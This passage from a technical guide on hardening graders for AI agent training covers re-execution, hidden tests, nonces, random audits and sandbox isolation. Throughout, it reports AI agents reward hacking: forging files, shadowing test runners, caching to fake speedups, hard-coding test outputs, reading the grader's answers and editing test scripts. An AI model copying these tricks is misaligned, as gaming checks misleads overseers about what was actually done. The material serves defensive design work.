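If the grader rewards each link separately, an agent can earn most of the milestone reward for work on toy data. Suppose it skips a compute-intensive preprocessing step, forges an output file with ten rows, and does all the later steps honestly on those rows. The forged link fails, but every later link passes because those files really do follow from the forged one. The grader can prevent this by rewarding a step only if all earlier links hold, but then an agent that makes an honest mistake in the first step also loses every later reward.

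Hashes also require exact equality, so a different column order or a rounding difference in the last decimal place changes the hash. For one task on tidying a table, Thaman's grader converts the file to a standard form before comparing bytes. For extracted features, which are mostly decimal numbers, it compares values within a tolerance.

Recomputing an agent's output removes the reward for faking it, but agents may still try. In Thaman's runs, exploit rates rose sharply when chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against criteria the agent can't test itself, and Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when agents can't verify their own work. The explanation is tentative because there were only five chains of each length per model and a longer chain offers more opportunities to cheat. The models had also finished training, so they couldn't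 learn that faking earned nothing.

### Multi-step SWE

Zeng and colleagues apply re-execution to much larger pieces of work in their benchmark, Multi-step SWE. It has 69 software tasks with 574 steps in total, and each task is a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes a Lua 5.1 interpreter in Java and then upgrades it, release by release, to Lua 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left after the previous one.

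When the agent stops, the system copies its workspace into a separate container that holds the grader for that step. The grader ignores any compiled program in the workspace and rebuilds it from the agent's source code. It then tests the new requirements, using cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that changes nothing gets no reward. In most tasks, it also re-tests behaviour from earlier steps. The reward is 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. The next step goes ahead either way, and the agent can repair earlier work during it.

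The graders check the running program wherever they can. For example, after an upgrade of the web framework Rails, the grader starts the application and reads the version from it, because an agent could edit the file that lists the version. The Lua tests include programs that must stop with an error, which catches an interpreter that runs every program to the end. A group of tests that runs fewer cases than it declares gets zero, so an agent can't pass by keeping the difficult tests from running.

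Re-testing makes faking a step harder, because the fake has to pass every later grader that tests the same behaviour. It also penalises honest faults, because a fault left unrepaired can fail the next step too. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of steps that followed a failed one, though part of this gap probably comes from easy tasks and strong models producing runs of passes.

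In 18 of the tasks, the agent has to make existing functions faster without changing their output. The reward for such a step is

$$r = c \cdot v,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the outputs are correct, including those of functions from earlier steps, and 0 otherwise. The factor $v$ is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The speedup is a geometric mean over the step's functions. If one function becomes 4 times faster and another 9 times, the result is $\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 6$. A function that becomes slower counts as 1.

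Because the factors multiply, code earns nothing if its output is wrong or it runs too slowly. The speed condition was much harder to meet. About 94% of the results had correct outputs, and 88% of the steps that missed full credit were correct but not fast enough. An agent under training would therefore gain more from faking the timing than from faking the outputs.

### Fakes that survived a re-run

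During development, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders with submissions designed to pass without doing the required work. Whenever an attack succeeded, they added a check and tested it against the attack and the reference solutions. Several of these attacks worked even though the grader ran the agent's code itself.

In a Java migration task, the submission contained a class with the same name as the standard test runner, and this class reported every test as passing. Java uses the first class it finds with a given name, so the grader ran the submission's class instead of the real test runner. The grader now puts its own test runner first in the search order.

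Another task asked for a compiler for Protocol Buffers, a data format, written from scratch in C. The agent submitted a small wrapper around the official compiler, which was stored in the source folder as a compressed file and unpacked during the build. Rebuilding from source didn't expose the wrapper, because the official compiler was part of the source and its output was correct. Re-running a program can show that it works, but not that the agent wrote it, so the grader now scans every file the agent can write, including the contents of compressed files, for the official code.

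The third attack was the cache in the cryptographic library, which produced an apparent speedup of 194 times, compared with 38 for the reference solution. A timing test usually calls a function many times and averages the results to reduce noise, and the cache sped up the repeated calls. The grader now changes the input on every timed call. It also generates its inputs at grading time and uses different ones for the correctness and speed tests, so a function cannot reuse outputs it stored during the correctness test.

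Zeng and colleagues test every model under the same hardened graders, so their results don't measure how much these defences reduce hacking. The results also don't rule out remaining timing fakes. The largest speedup with correct output was 215 times, while the highest threshold for any step was 37.6 times. That speedup may be real, but a result like that should be inspected before anyone trains on it.

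### Measuring speed in the grader

Agents seem prone to faking speed milestones. Performance tasks had the highest exploit rates of the four task families in Thaman's benchmark. In one reasoning trace, the model noted that adjusting the number of iterations would improve the reported speedup without making the code much faster. Thaman's rule for these tasks is to count only times measured by the grader and to use the agent's own timings at most as a consistency check.

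Most of the evidence on timing comes from GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, ran an AI agent that optimizes kernels on 235 problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. Even when the grader holds the stopwatch, there are several ways to fool it:

- A GPU can work through several queues of operations at once. A kernel can put its work on a second queue while the timer watches only the first. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a test that times a whole application from a separate process, so the hidden work either adds to the measured time or leaves the output wrong.
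- A kernel can return an object that looks like a finished result but does the calculation only when the grader reads it. *CANN Bench* (2026) requires a real, complete output before it accepts any timing.
- A kernel can reserve memory for its output and leave it unwritten. If that memory still holds the correct answer from the grader's reference run, the comparison passes. The test system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) isolates the reference outputs for this reason. It also restores numerical settings before it times the reference, because candidates had tried to change them for the whole process.

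Measuring run time accurately doesn't help if the task itself is faulty. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their optimization system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. After they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average was 1.49 times. One kernel had an apparent speedup of 124 times on a task that applies softmax to a single number shortly before the end. Softmax rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1, so its result for a single number is always 1. The kernel hard-coded that 1, so its output no longer depended on the expensive calculation before it.

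Changing the inputs wouldn't expose this kernel, because its answer is correct for every input. Lange and colleagues address this by filtering out tasks whose outputs barely change with the input or whose baseline is needlessly slow. A kernel for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, for instance, was 51 times faster than a baseline that did the multiplication inefficiently. Their benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states and estimates its running time in more than one way.

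For each problem, Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do the required arithmetic and move the data. They introduce this limit as a target for optimization, but it also provides another safeguard. If a measured time is below the limit, the timing is wrong, the kernel skipped part of the work, or the limit was miscalculated. This test works regardless of how a result was faked, but it can't catch a fake with a plausible speed.

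### Speed milestones in training

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with reinforcement learning on 6,000 kernel-writing tasks, using times measured by the grader as the reward. The agent could run the scripts that tested correctness and speed, but file permissions stopped it from editing them. The scripts compared outputs on five random inputs. For timing, they ran each kernel a few times to warm up, waited for the GPU to finish its work, and averaged repeated measurements. The researchers forbade calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions so that any gain had to come from the agent's own kernel.

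The reward has four levels. A kernel gets −1 if its output is wrong, 1 if it is correct, 2 if it is also more than 5% faster than PyTorch's ordinary execution, and 3 if it also beats the code from PyTorch's compiler by more than 5%. Dai and colleagues compared this with a reward equal to the measured speedup over the compiler. With the four-level reward, 96.8% of the final kernels were correct and faster than the compiler's code, compared with 60.4% with the speedup reward.

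They attribute the difference to noise and outliers in the raw speedups. They didn't measure hacking under either reward, so this isn't evidence that the four levels or the protected scripts reduced it. The levels do limit what a fake can earn. The cache from Multi-step SWE would earn about five times as much as the reference solution under a raw speedup reward, but both would probably earn 3 under the four levels. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect from a smooth curve. In its formula, a correct kernel earns about 0.55 if it matches the baseline and 0.77 if it is twice as fast, and the reward never exceeds 1. A fake still earns a high reward under either scheme early in training, when most genuine kernels are slower than the baseline.

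The 5% margin keeps noise from counting as progress. Suppose a kernel is exactly as fast as the baseline, and each measurement of its running time has a standard deviation of 5%. A single measurement would make it look more than 5% faster 16% of the time. If an agent could submit the kernel ten times and keep the best result, it would pass with probability $1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.82$. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces the standard deviation to 1%, which makes such a pass very rare. Dai and colleagues also gave the timing jobs exclusive use of a pool of 128 GPUs so that other programs couldn't disturb them.

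### Tolerances

Correct programs don't always produce identical numbers. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same decimals in a different order can change the last digits, and faster code often changes the order. Multi-step SWE requires identical output in 16 of its 18 optimization tasks and allows a stated tolerance in the other two, on video scaling and molecular simulation. Lin and colleagues set their tolerances from repeated runs of the reference program, which is a sensible way to measure normal variation.

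A tolerance that is too wide can let wrong outputs pass. If all the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and the grader allows an absolute error of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Lange and colleagues remove tasks with outputs in that range. A tolerance relative to the size of the outputs would also work if the grader handles values near zero separately.

Some programs are random by design. Dai and colleagues exclude random operations from their training tasks. When a milestone needs randomness, as in training a model, the grader can fix the seed or compare a statistic over several runs.

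### The cost of running everything again

Re-execution can be slow. Lange and colleagues estimate that compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, and Dai and colleagues trained with a batch size of 1,024. If each episode produced one kernel that compiled in a minute, a single training step would need 17 hours of compilation, or eight minutes if split across 128 machines. The actual total is higher because an agent compiles and tests repeatedly within an episode.

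Reusing results and screening code before running it both save time. Tehrani and colleagues store each evaluation's outcome and put submissions into a standard form, so repeated submissions don't need a fresh run. In Lange and colleagues' system, language models read each proposed kernel and predict whether it will compile, use memory correctly and give accurate numbers. Their predictions were right 73–82% of the time on small test sets, and screening raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. Screening is useful in a search, where losing a good candidate does little harm, but in training every wrong rejection would be a false negative, marking working code as a failure.

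A designer could also re-run a random sample and trust the rest, but this needs a penalty for fakes. With a milestone reward of 0.2 and a 10% chance of a re-run, a fake earns 0.18 on average if getting caught only means no reward. The penalty would have to exceed 1.8 to make the average reward for faking negative, and a penalty that large would severely punish an honest agent for any false negative.

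### Running hostile code

Running the agent's output can let that output tamper with the grader. The pipeline's `model.pkl`, for example, is a pickle file, a Python format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can execute commands stored inside it. Replacing the old existence test with a plain `load("model.pkl")` would catch the empty file, but it could also run code that writes the reward directly.

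A safer grader loads the model in a disposable process that has no access to the answers or the reward. The grader sends that process rows of data, takes back only predictions, and calculates the scores outside it. Alternatively, the task can require the model to be saved in a format that stores only numbers. In Multi-step SWE, the agent's code runs under a user account that can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs, and the grader terminates the agent's processes before it computes the reward. The section on isolating the grader covers these protections more generally.

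An agent can also submit code meant to break the grader. Multi-step SWE gives zero reward if the build fails or grading exceeds its time limit, so an agent gains nothing by causing a crash. However, an honest agent can then lose its reward because the machine was overloaded. Repeating the grading once on a fresh machine would help, as long as a second failure still means zero.

### Work the grader can't repeat

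Some milestones have no output to re-run. An agent may have negotiated with a person or read a web page that has since changed. A grader can't repeat the conversation or recover the old page, and it shouldn't resend an email to check whether the first one was sent.

In such cases, the environment can record the action when it happens. Thaman's step checks may require a log generated by a supplied tool that is protected from changes. This log is much better evidence than a file the agent writes, but only if the agent can't edit it or write a similar one by hand. It also shows only that the agent used the tool, which may be weak evidence of the quality of the work.

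Written explanations are also hard to check. In one of Thaman's task families, the agent finishes by reporting what it changed in a damaged dataset and by how much. The grader looks for the required sections and compares the numbers with its own recomputation. Even when the numbers are right, recomputation can't check whether the report gives the right reason for the damage.

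## Hidden and randomized checks

Re-running an agent's output tests it only on the inputs the grader uses. An agent that knows those inputs can prepare answers for them and skip the rest of the work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

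A grader can prevent this by keeping part of the check secret or by drawing part of it at random. There are four common ways to do so:

| Device | What the agent knows | What the grader draws | Fake it defeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out test | The instruction and the visible tests | Nothing: the hidden cases stay the same in every episode | A solution tailored to the visible tests |
| Fresh inputs | The instruction, and perhaps how the grader generates inputs | New inputs after the agent submits | The same, and answers learned in earlier episodes |
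| Nonce | A random value, from the moment the episode or step begins | A new value for each episode | A file made for another episode or prepared in advance |
| Random audit | That a fuller check may follow | Which accepted episodes get the fuller check | A fake that passes the ordinary check and fails the fuller one |

### Held-out tests

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test may do both in one query. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

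The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so their scores on those tests barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces worked alone but failed together. This is why one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. An agent can write such a program in good faith, so the gap between visible and held-out scores overstates how much agents cheat. Whether the agent cheated matters less for a milestone check, because passing either kind of program would be a false positive.

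Showing the agent harder tests is not a reliable substitute for hidden tests. When Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with two other ways of detecting hacks. Three commercial coding agents were given 154 difficult programming-contest problems. Each problem's folder contained the test cases and the script that ran them, and the agent could read and edit both. Gabor and colleagues had held out 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

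Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven of these as hacks and three as heuristics, which are programs that exploit patterns in the tests without solving the whole problem. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case, and each failed only one hidden test. Three other heuristics, written by Claude Code for clearly specified problems, passed every visible and hidden test.

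A language-model judge, GPT-5, did better. It read each problem and the code two of the agents submitted. On the clearly specified problems, it caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one legitimate program. The third method, detecting edits to the test files, flagged only Gemini CLI, which deleted or changed the test script in a handful of runs, though its solution was correct each time.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to a good judge, but this may not carry over to training. The comparison included only 12 hacks, and the reviewers mostly examined submissions that one of the detectors had flagged, so they could easily have missed a hack that no detector caught. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that the judges would probably do worse on a large codebase. Held-out tests are cheaper than a judge, and an agent can't change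 their results by writing a persuasive comment in the code.

### Fresh inputs

Suppose an agent's program is right on a share $p$ of all inputs. The grader draws $n$ inputs independently and requires a right answer on every one. The program then passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^n.$$

If every answer must be correct, a special-cased solution that is right on 60% of inputs passes a check on ten randomly drawn inputs with probability $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$. If the reward were instead the share of correct answers, the same solution would score 0.6 on average, however many inputs the grader drew.

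Ten draws are much less likely to catch a program that rarely fails. A program that is right on 90% of inputs passes all ten 35% of the time, and getting that below 1% takes 44 draws. For a program that is right on 99% of inputs, it takes 459.

The range of inputs the grader can draw also matters. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed an established suite of over 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The original suite didn't test for this, and a grader that drew only valid programs would never find the fault. A generator should therefore draw separately from each kind of input the instruction covers, including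 error cases and extreme values.

The grader also needs a way to check the output for a new input. It can compare the output with that of a reference solution run outside the sandbox, or it can test a property of the output. For example, it can check a sorting program by verifying that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Multi-step SWE uses fresh inputs for its timing tests too (see the previous section).

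A fake that passes only sometimes may not be worth learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes an experiment on arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty graders. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", only 0.6% of answers were correct by the end of training, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, probably because honest answers earned more reward. A fake that works half the time would still be worth learning on a milestone that honest agents seldom reach.

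Designers can look for such faults before any training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the grader by sending it many generated submissions to find wrong ones that it accepts. The paper warns in particular about graders that run only visible tests or accept a program's printed output as proof that it works.

### Why a fixed hidden test wears out

In training, an agent attempts the same task many times. It never sees the hidden test, but its reward depends on the test's results, so the model gradually learns about the test from the reward.

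Suppose the grader in the pipeline example always checks yes-or-no predictions on the same ten hidden rows, in the same order, and requires all ten to be right. A script that ignores the data and returns ten fixed answers passes with probability 1 in 1,024. If training visits the task 20 times with eight episodes each, and every episode submits random guesses, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. If one does, the algorithm reinforces those ten answers, and they pass again on every later visit. If the grader drew new rows each time, a script that had passed once would have the same 1-in-1,024 chance on its next attempt.

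More detailed verdicts reveal the hidden answers in fewer submissions. If the grader reports how many of the ten answers were right, an agent can change one answer at a time and watch the count. After ten submissions it can work out all the answers and pass on the eleventh. If the grader shows the count after each submission, the agent can do all of this within one episode. The agent can read a milestone verdict and use it to plan its next attempt, whereas a pass or fail at the end of the episode reaches the model only through training.

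An optimizer can select a fake solution even when a genuine one is available. The lookup-table compiler came from AIDE, a search program that repeatedly prompts an agent to improve the most promising version so far. Earlier in the search, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

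Longer optimization can make this worse. In an earlier study of GPU kernels, which Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix, agents repeatedly improved code against a visible speed test. After 10 steps, 26.4% of tasks showed an improvement in visible speed but not in the hidden measure. After 100 steps, the share was 57.8%. A pass or fail result from a hidden test gives agents less information per attempt than a visible score, so the same divergence should take longer.

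The simplest remedy is to draw new test cases for every episode and withhold the hidden tests' results until the episode ends. The agent can still run visible tests while it works. The grader should also score only the last submission, because repeated attempts weaken the check even when the cases are new each time. If an agent could submit the 60% solution 100 times and needed only one pass, it would succeed about 45% of the time. The designer can also keep a separate set of tests that never affects the reward, and compare its results with the training reward to see whether the training check has started to fail.

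### Testing the same answer on a renamed problem

Sometimes the grader can randomize the problem without needing a new answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones travel east, such as "a train travels east if it has a red car." The usual check applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the correct directions. A model can pass that check by listing the answers, such as "train 0 and train 3 travel east," instead of finding a rule.

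Helff and colleagues rename every train and car at random, leave their colours and other properties unchanged, and apply the same rule again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because its names no longer exist. Renaming also catches a disguised list, such as a rule that a train travels east if it contains one of ten specific cars.

Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 puzzles and counted answers that passed the usual check but failed the renamed one. GPT-5-nano gave such answers on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, and the full GPT-5 did on one. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort but more than 80 across all puzzles at high effort. Models that they classify as trained without automatically checked rewards, including GPT-4o, gave none. But two of the three Olmo models trained with such rewards also gave none, so this kind of training doesn't always produce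 the shortcut.

Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. One copy received its reward from the usual check. From about step 250, its reward kept rising while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart. The other copy received its reward from the renamed check, and its two scores stayed close throughout. This is good evidence that the renamed check stopped the model from learning the shortcut, although the experiment covers only one model and one kind of puzzle.

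The renamed check doesn't have to be secret, because a model couldn't predict the new names even if it were given the grader's exact method for choosing them. But renaming doesn't change the trains' properties, so a rule that described every eastbound train in full would probably pass too. The grader would have to sample new trains to catch such a rule.

### A nonce in the pipeline

A nonce is a random value that the environment creates for one task instance and that the agent's outputs must contain or depend on. In the pipeline, the environment could give each row of the raw data a random code when the episode begins. The instructions would require the agent to keep each code with its row in the preprocessed data, the training and test files, and the file of test predictions. The grader would then look up the codes in its own copy of the raw data.

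| Submission | Do the codes match? | Check that would catch the fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest files | Yes | |
| Files saved from an earlier episode | No | The nonce |
| Ten invented rows in place of the preprocessed data | No | The nonce |
| Correct codes next to random feature values | Yes | Recomputing the features |
| Correct codes next to invented predictions, with an empty `model.pkl` | Yes | Loading the model and repeating the predictions |

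The codes show that the agent made the files for this episode's data, but not that it did the right computation, because it can copy the codes into a new file and invent the rest. `model.pkl` contains no rows, so it can't carry the codes, and the agent could add new codes to an old model's predictions.

The environment can make the computation depend on the nonce. For instance, the instruction could require the agent to hash each row's code and put the row in the test set if the result is divisible by five. The grader could then check the agent's work by recomputing the exact split, and a split reused from an earlier episode would contain the wrong rows. Thaman's recomputed hashes link files in a similar way, but they can rule out an old file only if the data differ between instances.

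A nonce can also provide evidence of actions that leave no trace, such as reading a file. If the file contains a random code that the agent has to include in its later output, the agent can't skip the file, though it could still search for the code and ignore everything else. The environment can also withhold a later step's nonce until the earlier step passes its check, so the agent can't prepare the later file in advance.

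Each attempt needs a new code, because the model could learn codes that repeat. Thaman's software generates instances from fixed seeds, which makes evaluations repeatable, but reusing a seed in training would produce the same codes again. A later section covers the measured effect of randomized outputs.

### Random audits

A random audit applies a fuller check to some of the episodes that the ordinary grader accepted. For the pipeline, the ordinary check might load the model and score it, while the audit repeats the whole training run. The grader should choose which episodes to audit after the agent has finished, so the agent can't behave differently in those episodes.

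Audits supply information that the grader's verdicts can't. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for training with automatically checked rewards. They compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the grader gives the same verdicts in both, the responses, rewards and model updates are also the same, so no monitor can distinguish the two cases using the training records alone. A monitor can still succeed if it also has information about the task itself or the true results for some responses.

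Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a grader that reads only the last two digits of a 12-digit answer. The model receives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, then 112122 becomes 212112211212. The prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one mistake before them. A model that copies the hint passes the check with a wrong answer.

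They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. The table shows the results on test prompts, averaged over five training runs for each method.

| Training | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO with the faulty grader | 99.4% | 2.2% |
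| With audits of all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Each audit checked whether all 12 digits were right. The algorithm used the fakes it found to estimate which change to the model would make fakes more common, then made the opposite change. It removed any part of this correction that would have changed how often the grader accepted answers. A simpler version without that last step learned more slowly but reached 96.1% with a quarter of the accepted answers audited. Auditing a quarter took an average of 72 audits per run, versus 293 for auditing all of them.

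When the algorithm audits a quarter of the answers, it counts each fake it finds four times, to account for fakes among the answers it didn't audit. The penalty for random re-runs in the previous section follows the same principle. Moya and colleagues also rescaled the correction to be at least as large as the ordinary training step, so that it could outweigh the effect of the reward.

The experiment favoured audits because every prompt contained the same kind of hint, the fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy it, and the audits were always right. An agent in a real environment may find many different ways to fake its work, and a fuller check of that work will sometimes be wrong. An audit that wrongly rejected honest work would push the model away from it, with the same extra weight as a correct rejection.

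Audits also measure how often the ordinary grader accepts fakes. If 5 of 50 randomly audited accepted episodes turn out to be fakes, about 10% of all accepted episodes probably are. If the audit finds none in 50, the true share could still be as high as 6%.

### Hidden requirements and honest work

A hidden check can penalize honest agents if it tests something the instruction doesn't require. An agent can't meet a requirement it wasn't given, and in training it gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. It may also learn to guess what the grader checks instead of following the instruction.

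The EvilGenie results suggest that unstated requirements encourage hacking too. In nine of the problems, the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid outputs. Codex hardcoded answers to test cases in four of the nine, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. On the other 145 problems, no agent did so more than three times. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference is large and easy to explain, since hardcoding or changing the tests was practically the only way to pass some of the nine.

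Designers can meet this objection by stating every graded behaviour in the instruction and hiding only the test cases. SpecBench does this. Its instructions define each feature and state that users will combine them, and a reference program passes all the visible and held-out tests. In the pipeline, the instruction should state that the model needs an F1 of at least 0.70 on unseen rows from the same source, and that every file must keep the row codes. Only the rows need to be secret. Knowing the requirements doesn't help an agent fake the result, because the easiest way to do well on unknown rows is usually to train a model.

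A designer can test whether an instruction is complete by giving it to several people or models who haven't seen the tests and comparing their solutions on the hidden cases. If careful solutions disagree, either the instruction is ambiguous or some solutions are wrong, and the designer should find out which before training begins.

Even with a complete instruction, legitimate programs will sometimes fail a hidden case, as four did in EvilGenie. The grader can allow for this by drawing more cases and tolerating one failure. With ten draws and no failures allowed, a program that is right on 99% of inputs passes 90% of the time, and the special-cased program that is right on 60% passes 0.6% of the time. With twenty draws and one failure allowed, the nearly correct program passes 98% of the time and the special-cased one 0.05%.

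## Isolating the grader and repairing it under attack

Hidden tests and re-execution both depend on the agent being unable to read the grader's files or change its programs. In many environments it can do both. Thaman, who notes that SWE-bench keeps test files in a workspace the agent can read, set up the unprotected version of the Reward Hacking Benchmark the same way. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain request identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. Instead, it listed the task folder, found the grader's index, and copied the identifiers with two commands. When Thaman removed the index from the sandbox, the model did the task honestly.

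### Layers of isolation

An agent can tamper with the grader even when the answers are kept out of the sandbox. Harbor is a framework for running agent tasks, built by the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In Harbor, a test script writes the reward to a file inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. An agent that worked in the same container could have replaced the interpreter that runs the script or left a background process that overwrites the reward file.

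Designers can close these routes with several layers of isolation. In the pipeline example, they would work like this:

| Layer | What it prevents | What the agent can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only task folder | Editing the raw data or `check_submission.py` | Read everything in the folder |
| Only the current step's inputs in that folder | Copying test labels or stored answers | Guess them |
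| One output folder that the grader reads | Leaving files for the grader in other places | Put anything in that folder |
| Grader in a separate container | Replacing the interpreter, test runner or libraries | Hand over harmful files |
| Submitted code runs without privileges | Code inside `model.pkl` reading the labels or changing the tests | Return false predictions |
| Reward stored where neither the agent nor its code can write | Overwriting the reward | Pass a weak test |
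| Zero reward when grading breaks | Earning reward by crashing the grader | Crash it and get nothing |

Thaman's protected environment has most of these layers. Its only workspace folders are the read-only task folder, the output folder, and a scratch folder that the grader ignores, where the agent can put temporary files.

The privilege layer applies to both the agent and the grader. In Harbor, a task can specify which operating-system user the agent runs as, which limits what the agent can change while it works. The grader needs to run submitted code under a similar limit, such as the restricted user account in Multi-step SWE.

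Zero reward has to be the default at every stage of grading, as in this sketch:

```
reward = 0
try:
    outputs = parse_strictly(received_files)
    results = run_tests(outputs, time_limit)
    if results.names == expected_tests and results.all_passed:
        reward = 1
except Exception:
    reward = 0
save_outside_sandbox(reward)
```

The comparison with `expected_tests` is easy to leave out, but it rejects test runs that ended early, as the case count in Multi-step SWE does. Strict parsing also matters. If a report lists the same score twice with different values, a lenient parser picks one, and the agent may be able to exploit that choice.

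### The files that cross the boundary

A grader in its own container still reads whatever the agent hands over. The output specification is the list of files that the system copies from the agent's sandbox to the isolated grader. Harbor (2026) added this kind of grading in May 2026. For the pipeline, the settings would look like this:

```
artifacts = ["/workspace/output/model.pkl",
             "/workspace/output/report.json"]

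[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"
```

If the list named the whole workspace instead, the system might also copy an edited `check_submission.py`, and a grader that ran this copy would be no safer than before. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026) describes a real case in which the task was to fix a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. The grader ran in a fresh container but received the agent's entire application folder, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. The repair limited the transfer to the one file the agent was asked to fix and added tests that belonged to the grader.

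The researchers generate the initial list automatically. To find out what a task produces, they run its reference solution in a throwaway container, compare the files before and after (a state diff), and add the paths that the tests mention. The list is deliberately broad at first and usually includes the whole working folder, because leaving out a necessary file would make every honest attempt fail. The grader's container starts from the original environment, without the reference solution's changes. Otherwise an agent that submitted nothing might pass on the reference solution's work.

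### Taking the snapshot at a milestone

A final check runs after the agent has finished, but a milestone check grades work in an environment that the agent will keep using. Harbor's *Multi-step tasks* (2026) describes tasks in which the agent goes through a series of steps in one shared environment, and each step has its own instruction and grader. Harbor copies the listed files after every step, and each step can have a separate grading container. Changes made in the sandbox after the copy can't affect the verdict on that step.

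The agent's background processes don't carry over into the grading container, but they may keep running in the shared environment. A process from one step could change files during a later step. It could also change files while they are being copied, so that the grader gets `model.pkl` from one moment and `report.json` from another. Pausing the shared environment before copying prevents this mismatch. The designer can also end leftover processes between steps, unless a later step needs them.

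Evidence may also be in other containers, such as a database that the agent wrote to or a server that logged its requests. Harbor shuts down all containers before separate grading, so the task has to list a database dump or a log file as an output. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, its software, which can run Harbor tasks, copies files from the agent's container, stops that container, and only then collects evidence from the other services. This order prevents the agent's processes from altering the database while the system is reading it.

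A grader that receives only files can't check whether a program was running. In the virtual display task, it would have to start the display itself from the agent's configuration. This takes more work, but it also keeps the fake process from passing the check, because that process stays in the sandbox. If the milestone requires a service to be up at a particular moment, the environment can send the service a request from outside the agent's container and record the response before shutting anything down.

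The designer must also decide whether the agent may change a file after it passes a milestone check. In Thaman's protected environment, the software that runs the episode copies earlier files into the next step's read-only folder, so the agent can't rewrite them. This suits a pipeline with fixed stages but would be wrong for Multi-step SWE, where agents are supposed to repair earlier code. For such a task, the designer can keep the old copy as evidence for the old milestone and test the new version separately.

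### How many graders a determined agent can beat

An isolated grader can still run a weak test. In one command-line task, an agent had to make a service wait until a disk was available. It wrote the required setting in a comment, where it had no effect, but the test searched for the setting's text and passed the solution. Another agent had to write a script that diagnoses disks, and its script ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk by its name, such as "healthy_ssd". Both fake solutions are ordinary output files, so they would pass the same tests in a separate container.

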